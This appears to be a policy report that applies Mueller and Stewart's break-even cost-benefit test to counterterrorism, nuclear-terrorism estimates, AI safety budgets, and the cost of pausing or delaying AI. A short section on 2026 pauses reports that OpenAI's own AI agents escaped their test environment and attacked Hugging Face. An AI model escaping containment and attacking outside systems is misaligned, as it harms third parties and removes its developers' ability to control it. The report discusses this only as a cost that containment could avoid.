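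*Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2010) lists 20 steps that must all succeed in what Mueller considers the most likely route to a terrorist nuclear attack. The plotters must find poorly guarded uranium and corrupt several insiders, who must all stay loyal. They must get the uranium across borders during a manhunt, set up a machine shop without arousing suspicion, and build a bomb from precise blueprints without being able to test it. Then they must smuggle the bomb, which weighs a ton or more, into the target country. Mueller calls the likelihood of success "vanishingly small". A group with a 50% chance of completing each step would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. At Bunn's rate of 0.6 attempts a year, the probability of a success would be about 1 in 1.7 million a year.

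Mueller's list would give Bunn's figure of 5.6 percent per attempt if the chance of success at each step were 87 percent. In effect, the two disagree about whether a capable group succeeds at a typical step half the time or nearly nine times in ten, and neither has data that could settle the question.

Multiplying 20 even chances exaggerates the difficulty. Several of Mueller's steps (no leaks from the team, no curious neighbors, no detection by the police) are nearly the same task of keeping a secret, so a group that manages one will probably manage the others. The number of steps is also arbitrary. Mueller remarks that he could have split some of them further, and each extra step at even odds would halve the estimated chance of success. His list also covers only one route to a bomb, while Bunn allows for four.

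Other forecasts were higher than Bunn's. The political scientist Graham Allison judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not, which means at least 7 percent a year. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent a year. The nuclear analyst behind the blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) thought Garwin's figure was about ten times too high, though he had himself co-written an article on how terrorists might build a bomb.

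The next table shows how much of the expected loss the extra $75 billion a year would have to remove under each estimate, using Bunn's $4 trillion loss. The estimates cover different places, so the comparison is rough.

| Estimate | Yearly probability | Expected loss a year | Share the $75 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 20 percent | $800 billion | 9 percent |
| Allison | 7 percent | $270 billion | 28 percent |
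| Bunn | 3.4 percent | $136 billion | 55 percent |
| Bunn, with the chances of getting material and of building a bomb halved | 0.8 percent | $32 billion | more than all of it |
| Bunn's low case, 1 percent a decade | 0.1 percent | $4 billion | more than all of it |
| Mueller's 20 steps at even odds | 1 in 1.7 million | $2 million | more than all of it |

Halving two of Bunn's guesses turns a possible pass into a clear fail. The table treats each estimate as the risk without the new spending. This slightly understates the case for the spending, because much of it was already under way in the world Bunn described.

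The years since then provide some evidence. If Garwin had been right, the chance of getting from 2007 to 2026 without an explosion would have been between 1 and 2 percent. Bunn's figures implied about a 50 percent chance of twenty years without one, so the lack of an explosion is only weak evidence against them. Governments also spent billions of dollars on nuclear security during that time, and the risk may have fallen. Insurance prices can't supply a reliable estimate either. Warren Buffett, who owns several reinsurance companies, barred his businesses from covering nuclear terrorism, according to an article from NDU Press (2018).

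Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, conclude that nobody should put a number on the probability of nuclear terrorism. They report yearly estimates from 1 in 3 billion to more than 1 in 2, though the top of that range seems to be Allison's forecast, which was for a decade. They point out that Bunn's black-market figures are based on two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which managed to buy nuclear material. They would use such models only to find out where experts disagree. Their criticism of the estimates is fair, but a government still has to choose a budget, and any budget implies some view of the probability, even if nobody states a number.

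Both sides favor spending on the security of nuclear material. In one of Bunn's examples, better security at nuclear sites cuts the ten-year probability of a nuclear attack from 29 to 14 percent, which on his numbers is worth about $76 billion a year. He compares searching for smuggled bombs at the border to a football team defending a goal line thousands of kilometers long. Mueller and Stewart would also put the money into tracking nuclear material, and into stings against people who sell it. Even if the probability were only 1 percent a decade, halving it would be worth $2 billion a year. The nuclear columns therefore justify guarding uranium much better than they justify guarding office buildings.

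### Was 11 September an aberration?

There is more evidence about the attacks of 2001 than about attacks that have never happened. Mueller and Stewart call the 2001 attacks an aberration because no other terrorist attack has done even a tenth as much damage.

That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Terrorism is a heavy-tailed harm, meaning that rare extreme cases account for much of the total expected loss. In such data, the largest event is often several times the size of the next largest. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the 2001 attacks were, given the attacks terrorists had carried out everywhere else.

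They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the 2001 attack on New York (2,749 deaths in their data) and fitted a curve to the remaining attacks that killed at least ten people. They first tried a power law, in which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as they become deadlier. With their estimate of the slope, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. They refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamplings of the data to allow for chance in which attacks occurred.

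On the fitted curve, a deadly attack has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing 2,749 people or more. That is tiny, but terrorists had 13,274 tries:

1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

Using a power law, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 30 percent chance of at least one attack as large as those of 2001 in the forty years they studied. A looser version of the power law gave 35 percent. Two other curves, which fit the data about equally well but make extreme attacks rarer, gave 11 and 19 percent. They conclude that the size of the 2001 attacks should not be considered a statistical outlier.

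Both descriptions can be right. A probability of 11 to 35 percent over forty years means roughly one such attack somewhere in the world every 94 to 340 years. An attack at that rate is not a freak event, but it isn't a sign of many more to come either. Clauset and Woodard's result is mainly evidence against treating the 2001 attacks as so unusual that planners can ignore them.

The result also doesn't justify the spending. These probabilities describe a world that already had some security, so the risk without any would be higher. If older measures removed 45 percent of the risk, as Mueller and Stewart guess, the highest of the four estimates becomes one attack every 52 years. Justifying the $75 billion would take 0.75 attacks a year, about 40 times as many, even assuming that every such attack in the world would hit the United States. When Clauset and Woodard also accounted for the type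 of weapon, the top of their uncertainty range was an 84 percent chance of such an attack over the forty years. With the same adjustment for older measures, that is still about a ninth of the rate needed.

The result for the FBI's $3 billion is closer. If the bureau removes 90 percent of the risk, the spending passes the test only if an attack like those of 2001 would happen at least once every 60 years without it. The highest estimate is just above that rate.

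The curve may be unreliable. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), which introduced the journal's debate on the study, reports that other statisticians questioned how to model such extreme events and whether attacks are independent of each other. Clauset and Woodard themselves say it would be "foolish" to believe in a strong sense that the process behind terrorism never changes. For international attacks alone, the curve has such a heavy tail that the average death toll is infinite, which is a problem for any method that relies on averages. The data contain no nuclear explosion, so they can't settle the disagreement between Bunn and Mueller.

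The chance of a huge attack depends heavily on how many attacks of any size terrorists carry out, because each is another draw from the same distribution. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year worldwide, and 4 to 12 percent if there were 400. Stopping ordinary plots therefore gives some protection against a huge attack.

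### Paying more because people are afraid

People fear some deaths more than others, particularly when the danger is unfamiliar and beyond their control. The study for the Department of Homeland Security gave this reason for doubling the value of a life in terrorism cases.

Doubling the value placed on each death makes the most difference to small attacks that do little other damage. It almost doubles the loss from the Fort Hood shootings, so the break-even number falls from 1,500 attacks a year to about 760. It makes little difference to the Boston bombing, where most of the cost was disruption. For the attacks of 2001, it raises the loss from $200 billion to $220 billion, and the break-even number falls from 0.75 attacks a year to 0.68.

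Suppose the $75 billion a year saved all 104 people whom terrorists killed in an average year before 2002. Counting only lives, the spending would break even only if each life were worth $720 million. That is about a hundred times the ordinary value of a life, whereas the premium proposed in the study would double the ordinary value.

Doubling the value of a life lost to terrorism may also count fear twice, because Mueller and Stewart already add each attack's side-effects separately, and they argue that the doubled value includes many of the same costs. For example, their 2011 book cites an estimate of 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003 among people who drove because they feared flying or disliked the new airport screening after September 11. At $7.5 million each, those deaths cost $17 billion, almost as much as the lives lost in the attacks. An analyst should count the costs of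 fear, but only once. Mueller and Stewart also note that Fort Hood seems to have caused little widespread anxiety, so a fixed premium on every terrorism death would be too high there.

Their more basic reply is that officials should be roughly risk-neutral, meaning they should weigh a small chance of a large loss by the average loss it implies, as the benefit formula does. The White House budget office tells agencies to do this. An official who spends money on a dreaded risk when it would save more lives elsewhere is choosing to let more people die. Mueller and Stewart report that even the most risk-averse assumptions they could model did not justify the department's spending, and that neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nor the Environmental Protection Agency comes near that level of caution.

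The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom they quote, argues that government should respect a special concern about a risk when it comes from people's values, but should not act on it when it comes from factual mistakes. Policy should take account of people who know the odds and still care more about murder than about accidents, while those who think terrorism is as common as car crashes need better information.

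Risk neutrality doesn't help Mueller and Stewart with the nuclear case, though. They want officials to use average rather than worst-case estimates, but when a harm is heavy-tailed, the average depends on the worst cases. A risk-neutral official who accepts Bunn's numbers has to count an expected loss of $136 billion a year.

For the very largest losses, some risk aversion is also reasonable, because a dollar matters more to a country that has just become much poorer. The Grand Central bomb would cost a little over a third of a year's national income at the time. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, and the whole loss falls in one year, the loss counts for about a quarter more than its dollar value. That adjustment is tiny compared with the disagreement over the probability.

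### The wars that followed

The largest cost that Mueller and Stewart leave out is war. Among the works they cite is a 2008 book by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes called *The Three Trillion Dollar War*, about Iraq. Adding $3 trillion to the loss from the 2001 attacks changes the break-even number a great deal:

$75 billion ÷ ($3.2 trillion × 0.5) = 0.047 attacks a year

That is one attack every 21 years, instead of three every four years. It is still more frequent than the one every 52 years calculated above, but the gap is now a factor of two or three, and using the top of Clauset and Woodard's range would close it.

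Mueller and Stewart treat the wars that followed the 2001 attacks as America's choice, and they point to earlier attacks that did not lead to a similar response. In 1985 terrorists bombed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. In proportion to population, Canada's loss was about the same as America's in 2001, but Canada did not invade any country. The United States also did not react massively after terrorists bombed its troops in Lebanon in 1983 and an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. Mueller and Stewart add that security spending did not replace war after 2001, since the United States did both.

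This is good advice to a president, but it doesn't settle whether to count the cost of a war. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention has to predict what the government would do after an attack, which may differ from what it ought to do. If another attack like those of 2001 would bring another such war, then preventing the attack also saves the cost of the war. If the chance of a war is one in three, the average loss per attack is $1.2 trillion, and the spending would have to prevent one attack every eight years to be justified. Most of Clauset and Woodard's estimates still imply that such attacks are far rarer than that.

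The $75 billion therefore clearly fails the test for shootings, for bombings and for attacks as deadly as those of 2001, as long as such an attack doesn't set off a war costing trillions. It still fails if the value of a life is doubled or the heavy tail is taken into account. For nuclear attacks, the result depends on a contested probability. The spending would pass only if that probability were at least as high as Bunn's estimate and general homeland security, much of it spent on guarding buildings, removed around half of the nuclear risk. The second condition is harder to defend.

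## What do AI safety measures cost, including the cost of delay?

Between 2001 and 2011 the United States spent an extra $690 billion on domestic security, by Mueller and Stewart's count, and lost another $417 billion that appears in no security budget. More than half of that loss, $245 billion, was lost output and consumer benefits. Airport screening took $100 billion worth of passengers' time. Mueller and Stewart also listed costs they didn't add up, such as the extra fuel airlines burn to carry heavier cockpit doors, and the crimes police might have stopped if they hadn't been preoccupied with terrorism.

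In counterterrorism, direct spending was larger than these hidden losses. The reverse is probably true of AI safety, because spending is still small and a delay could hold back gains across the economy.

### Money from foundations and governments

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main charitable funders of AI safety work. Manifund is a small funder itself, and many of the bulletin's figures are best guesses from public information.

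| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
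| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Five smaller funders | $7 million | $78 million |
| Sum | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave more than 70 percent of the 2025 total.

The 2026 column is mostly plans, and some of them cover more than AI. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November.

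Even past spending is hard to measure. Coefficient's public database lists $324 million in 2025 grants from its fund for advanced AI. Adding its fund for catastrophic risks more broadly brings the total to the $409 million in the table. Coefficient says it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. The database omits some large grants, including one of $160 million that Coefficient announced in July 2026.

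Adding recipients' funding to funders' totals can count the same dollar more than once. For example, FAR.AI, a research group, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from several funders in the table, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 grant round, separately from his giving through Coefficient.

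Older totals are far lower. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with AI help, puts worldwide spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and compares that with what Charles Jones calculated the United States should spend. Some of the gap between $100 million and $566 million is probably growth, but the post doesn't specify what its figure includes. Using the larger number would make the ratio of recommended to actual spending more than five times smaller.

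Government institutes have much less money than the largest foundations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems for the US government, has $11 million for fiscal 2026 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). The administration has asked Congress for $28 million for 2027. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, though Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

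Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26 from the country's science department, DSIT. DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, so inflation will shrink its real budget each year. At $1.30 to the pound, it still has about seven times as much as CAISI, its American counterpart.

Charitable giving in 2025 and the two institutes together come to about $660 million a year, not counting what AI companies themselves spend on safety. That is less than 1 percent of the $75 billion a year that Mueller and Stewart tested.

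### What developers spend, and what counts as safety

AI developers publish little about their internal safety spending but more about their gifts. Manifund reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on AI agent safety and security. That is presumably Nvidia's own valuation, and the computing power may cost the company much less to provide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of a research fund of more than £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody has published how much each backer gave, so an analyst can't tell how much of the fund to count as government, corporate or charitable money.

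The larger difficulty is that people disagree about which work counts as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Protecting a model from theft keeps it away from criminals and also protects the company's most valuable asset. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 study catastrophic risks, 200 work on making models behave as intended, and 100 work on security. The company could truthfully say that 5, 25 or 35 percent of its researchers work on safety.

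Government budgets have the same problem. The request for CAISI's extra $17 million mentions testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also the worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance". NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, spends about five times as much on AI research and measurement as a whole, and some of that work also makes AI safer.

A proportionality test can avoid part of this argument. It requires only the cost of the measure being tested, so work that a company would do anyway to sell its product counts as part of the baseline. Mueller and Stewart similarly tested only the increase in security spending after 2001. But it is hard to know what a company would have done anyway, and developers have no reason to reveal it.

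### Why a share of AI investment proves little

The ratio of safety spending to total AI investment doesn't show whether the world neglects safety, because it leaves out the probability of a disaster, its size, and how much of the risk the spending removes. People often cite the ratio as proof of neglect because $660 million is tiny next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies invest in AI each year. If companies doubled their AI investment next year, the share going to safety would halve, whether or not AI had become more dangerous. By this measure, an expensive program that achieved nothing would also look better than a cheap fix that removed most of the danger.

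Comparing spending on two dangers is more useful than setting the budget for one as a fixed share of industry spending, such as tying airport security to what airlines spend on planes. Mueller and Stewart cite a finding that by 2008 federal homeland security spending exceeded spending on all crime by $15 billion. Crime kills far more Americans than terrorism does, so the comparison at least raises the question of whether the money was well allocated.

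Stating safety spending as a share of a company's resources can help hold the company to a promise. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported the following year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received it. Even if the company had kept the promise, outsiders would have learned only how much computing power the team used, not how much its research reduced risk.

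### The cost of complying with the law

The European Commission published cost estimates with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system would cost about €170,000 to supply and that meeting the new requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent. Checking that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The consultants who produced these figures listed the tasks the law would create, estimated the hours each would take, and multiplied by wages.

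The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank skeptical of technology regulation, used some of the same research and put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. It applied an overhead of 17 percent to AI investment in general. The consultants replied that the 17 percent figure was for a company building a high-risk system with none of the required procedures in place. As with the crash barrier in the road example, the cost and the benefit both depend on the baseline. A company that already has good procedures pays little to comply, but the law also adds little to its safety.

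Neither estimate is very informative about the worst harms people fear from AI. Both mainly cover ordinary software used for sensitive decisions and were published before the EU added duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. State legislators usually get an estimate of what a bill will cost the state's budget, but not of what it will cost companies. California's law mainly requires paperwork and reporting, such as publishing a safety plan and telling the state about serious incidents. If this takes 50 employees at $400,000 a year each, which is probably an overestimate, it costs each company $20 million a year, or $200 million for ten companies. Where the three states ask for the same documents, the companies pay for most of the work only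 once.

These sums are too small to matter much to companies that spend billions on training. A rule would become expensive if it delayed their product releases.

### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved a new model planned for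 release in October.

The direct cost of a short pause is modest because the staff go on working and the company can use the idle chips for something else. The bigger loss is in later sales. Suppose a developer's annual sales grow by $26 billion each year, and a two-week pause delays that growth by two weeks. Until the developer catches up, its annual sales are $1 billion lower than they would have been.

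That is the developer's loss, and the loss to society could be smaller or larger. If customers buy from a rival instead, most of the developer's loss is the rival's gain. If no rival has anything as good, customers lose too, because many would have valued the product at more than its price.

Some of the cost of the pauses is also due to the accidents that led to them. If OpenAI's agents had not escaped their test environment, the company would probably not have stopped training in August. Better containment would have avoided the cost of the pause as well as the damage at Hugging Face, so a proportionality test of containment should count both savings as benefits.

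### An extra year or two

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress. He asked for a much longer delay of "an extra year or two".

The cost depends mostly on how fast AI would otherwise make people richer and healthier. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. If new AI systems would add one percentage point to growth in each of the next ten years, a one-year delay would lower output by about 1 percent in each of those years, or roughly $300 billion a year and $3 trillion in all. A two-year delay would cost about $6 trillion. The cost of a one-year delay equals 40 years of the extra security spending that Mueller and Stewart tested.

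About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would cut that number by 1 percent, a one-year delay would mean 30,000 more deaths. At $10 million per life, that adds $300 billion to the cost of delay.

Both calculations assume gains on a scale that nobody has yet seen. They also assume that a delay would hold up all of those gains, but people would keep learning to use existing systems. The calculations should include only the growth that would come from newer systems. If that growth were a tenth of a percentage point, a year's delay would cost about $300 billion in lost output.

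### How much risk is growth worth?

Delay costs nothing if the delayed technology does more harm than good. Jones asked how to weigh the two in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, explains the paper for non-economists and extends it. In Jones's simplest version, a society can switch on an AI that makes it grow fast but has some chance each year of killing everyone. The society decides once how many years to leave the AI on. It should keep going until this equation holds:

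Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

Surveys suggest that Americans value an extra year of life at about six times what an average person consumes in a year. In this model, a society should use AI only while that multiple is below the growth rate AI brings divided by its yearly existential risk. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the ratio is 10, so the society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so the multiple rises, and the society switches the AI off when it reaches 10. At a 2 percent yearly risk the ratio is only 5, so the society should never switch the AI on.

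Under the formula, how long to run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times richer if they survive a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being instead levels off toward a ceiling, another common assumption in economics, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in both cases.

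Jones also considers an economic singularity, in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. If well-being has no ceiling, his planner would accept almost any risk short of certain extinction to reach it. Few people would accept such a risk, which is a good reason to doubt that well-being has no ceiling.

Jones's answer changes when AI saves lives as well as making people richer. Someone who already has plenty gains little from more consumption, but extra years of life keep their value better and can be compared directly with the risk of death. Take a person who has a 1 percent chance of dying each year and values each future year 1 percent less than the year before. Their remaining life is worth 50 years at full present value, or about 67 if AI halves their chance of dying. To get that improvement, they should accept up to a 25 percent chance of immediate death, even if AI makes them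 no richer. Houlden reports a cut-off near 25 percent in some of Jones's results.

The case for developing AI quickly therefore depends heavily on medical benefits. An AI that mostly makes office work cheaper justifies much less risk than one that cures cancer.

Jones assumed that the economy doesn't grow without AI. When Houlden allowed for 2 percent growth without it, the best length of time to run the AI before switching it off fell in one case from 37 years to 15, because society gives up less by switching it off.

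Houlden then modeled a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, losing around 0.4 percent of the value of the future. It did more good than harm only when extra money kept much of its value as people got richer, and either the planner cared a lot about the distant future or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. The largest gain was 3.27 percent. According to a correction, a code error in a related calculation of the best pause length had missed some cases in which pausing was worthwhile.

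### Waiting to learn

In Jones's model, people know the yearly risk from the start. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Todd Lensman, then a graduate student there, modeled a technology whose dangers people discover only by using it. According to Quartz, they concluded that it is best to adopt such a technology slowly. People can learn from limited use whether it is dangerous, and they can change course more easily before many industries depend on it.

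As an invented example, suppose companies could gain $100 billion a year by using a new AI system everywhere, or $40 billion by using it only where mistakes do little harm. Using it everywhere has a 10 percent chance of causing $3 trillion in irreversible damage. Limiting its use for a year therefore costs $60 billion. If that year would reveal the danger, the limit avoids an expected loss of $300 billion. If it would reveal nothing, companies face the same choice a year later and have given up $60 billion only to delay it.

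Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies left to themselves will adopt a new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the cost if something goes wrong. Taxes alone don't fix this in their model, so they suggest combining a tax with rules that keep the technology out of high-risk industries at first.

They also admit that their assumptions may be wrong. Using a technology more widely might teach people about its dangers faster. The economist Tyler Cowen has objected that a rival country might develop less safe AI in the meantime. They also assume that disasters come from widespread use, but if an AI system escaped from its developer's own computers, keeping it out of hospitals and banks would not prevent the harm.

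### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fears about AI, has since made the strongest case that delay is expensive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. He assumes that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would end aging. People would then die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, and the average remaining life would be 1,400 years instead of 40. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching it now lengthens the average life when:

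(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 97 percent

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to average remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Besides launching now or never, Bostrom's next model includes the option of launching later, when the system may be safer. People who die in the meantime miss the benefits, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if the risk falls enough to make up for their deaths. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, to match an average remaining life of 40 years. The actual death rate is only about 1 in 130 a year, or 62 million people (170,000 a day), because most people alive today are not old. For each death rate, the table shows the fraction of the risk that a year's wait would have to remove to be worthwhile.

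| Risk that launching now kills everyone | Fall needed if 1 in 40 people die each year | Fall needed if 1 in 130 people die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 46 percent | 13 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 3 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.4 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 80 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent |

If the risk today is 20 percent and a year of safety work would cut it to 18 percent, a one-year delay just about breaks even in Bostrom's version of the test. At the actual death rate, a cut to 19.4 percent would be enough. His model therefore overstates the cost of a short delay by a factor of about three. It understates the cost of long delays, during which today's population grows old.

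Even with the higher death rate, Bostrom's model doesn't support rushing when the risk is substantial and falling. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, the best course is to wait about three years and launch when the risk is around 10 percent. That is longer than the delay Amodei wants. Bostrom also finds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

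The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launch. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhat similar, since researchers already had the models they were worried about. Amodei's year or two would fit Bostrom's argument better if developers used it after building the system instead of spreading it over the years before.

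In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. He says in a note posted with the paper that he had meant to cover future generations too but left them out to keep it from growing even longer. Including them could reverse the result. In earlier work he argued that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position he sees in the paper "abhorrent". A commenter in the online discussion of the paper objected that people would cite the calculation as a reason to speed up, although it assumes away nearly all the practical and moral problems.

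The objection about misuse is fair, but Bostrom's narrow view of who counts is close to the one governments usually take, because the value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects only what living people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. A government that applied its usual methods to a delay would have to count the patients who die waiting.

### The travelers who drove

The closest parallel to these patients in Mueller and Stewart's work is the estimated 500 people a year who die on the road because airport security slowed short flights enough that they drove instead. Security budgets don't include these deaths, and the people who run the checkpoints don't see them.

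By that standard, the 30,000 American lives in the earlier example would be sixty times the yearly road deaths caused by passengers switching to driving. But the road estimate has better evidence, because analysts can estimate how many passengers switched and they know how dangerous driving is. Nobody can count the deaths from a year's delay to a drug that hasn't been invented yet. Bostrom himself points out that new medicines need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients, so even very capable AI might not save many lives at first.

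The road deaths also show that people may respond to a safety measure by doing something more dangerous. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen with AI. A pause might push development toward less careful companies or countries, or into military programs that outsiders can't inspect. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If a pause in one country moves the work elsewhere, people suffer the harms of the delay and still face the same danger, or a worse one.

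Fear of another attack also led people to drive instead of fly, so some of the 2,300 extra road deaths that Mueller and Stewart cite would have happened without any new security. Fear after a serious AI accident could also do harm, if governments halted useful systems along with dangerous ones. Something similar happened to nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A short delay now may avoid a longer one later by preventing such an accident.

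## How much must an AI safety measure reduce risk to pay for itself?

Mueller and Stewart's break-even analysis also lets people test an AI safety measure before they agree on how likely an AI disaster is. They can then debate whether a disaster is likely enough for the measure to pay for itself.

Neither Mueller nor Stewart appears to have published a test of AI spending. (Milton Mueller, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who writes about AI policy, is a different person.) The tables below are this report's own calculations, which follow Mueller and Stewart's method and use round numbers for the losses.

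### The break-even table

The smallest loss in the table is a $10 billion cyberattack, about what the White House estimated the NotPetya malware cost worldwide in 2017. The next is a $1 trillion catastrophe, the figure Mueller and Stewart used for a nuclear explosion at a major port. The largest is the death of all 340 million US residents, a loss of $3.4 quadrillion if each life is valued at $10 million.

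The costs range from $1 billion to $75 billion a year. The low end is somewhat more than the $660 million that charities and two government institutes spend, and the high end is the figure that Mueller and Stewart tested.

| Yearly cost | $10 billion cyberattacks to prevent | $1 trillion catastrophes to prevent | Cut needed in the yearly chance that everyone in the US dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 every 10 years | 1 every 1,000 years | 1 in 3.4 million |
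| $10 billion | 1 a year | 1 every 100 years | 1 in 340,000 |
| $75 billion | 7.5 a year | 1 every 13 years | 1 in 45,000 |

The bottom right entry comes from this division:

$75 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 0.000022

A program that cost as much as the whole expansion of homeland security would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by about 2.2 in 100,000.

The cost per person makes that surprisingly small figure easier to check. Spread over 340 million people, $75 billion is about $220 each. Each person would be paying $220 to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 45,000, which is about the same rate as paying $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. People often make purchases like this. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* compares AI safety to airbags, which federal law has required since the 1990s and which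 add several hundred dollars to the price of a car.

The $3.4 quadrillion is more than a hundred years of US output, so nobody could ever pay it. It is only the sum of what people would pay for very small cuts in risk, and the cuts in the table are small enough for the value of a statistical life to apply. The figure omits everyone outside the United States and everyone who would never be born. If an analyst valued all 8.2 billion people alive at $10 million each, the required cuts would be 24 times smaller.

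### Ordinary losses

The results for cyberattacks and trillion-dollar catastrophes look much like those for terrorism. To justify $75 billion a year by preventing cyberattacks, the measures would have to stop seven or eight attacks as costly as NotPetya every year. Very few attacks have cost as much as NotPetya did. Anyone arguing that AI will make such attacks common, as people argued in 2001 that dozens more terrorist attacks were coming, would have to explain why.

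Small budgets pass the test easily, as the FBI's did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has a budget of $11 million a year, would break even if it prevented one $10 billion cyberattack every 900 years. Britain's AI Security Institute would need to prevent one about every 117 years. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the federal government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in "neuro-symbolic" AI for uses where mistakes are dangerous. This kind of AI combines machine learning with explicit rules and logic. At $300 million a year, the investment would break even if it prevented one $10 billion loss every 33 years.

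The testing center could still cost $11 million a year and prevent nothing, which would be a small waste. But the risk reduction needed to justify the cost is so small that a skeptic has to argue that the center is close to useless, which is harder than arguing that it is overpriced.

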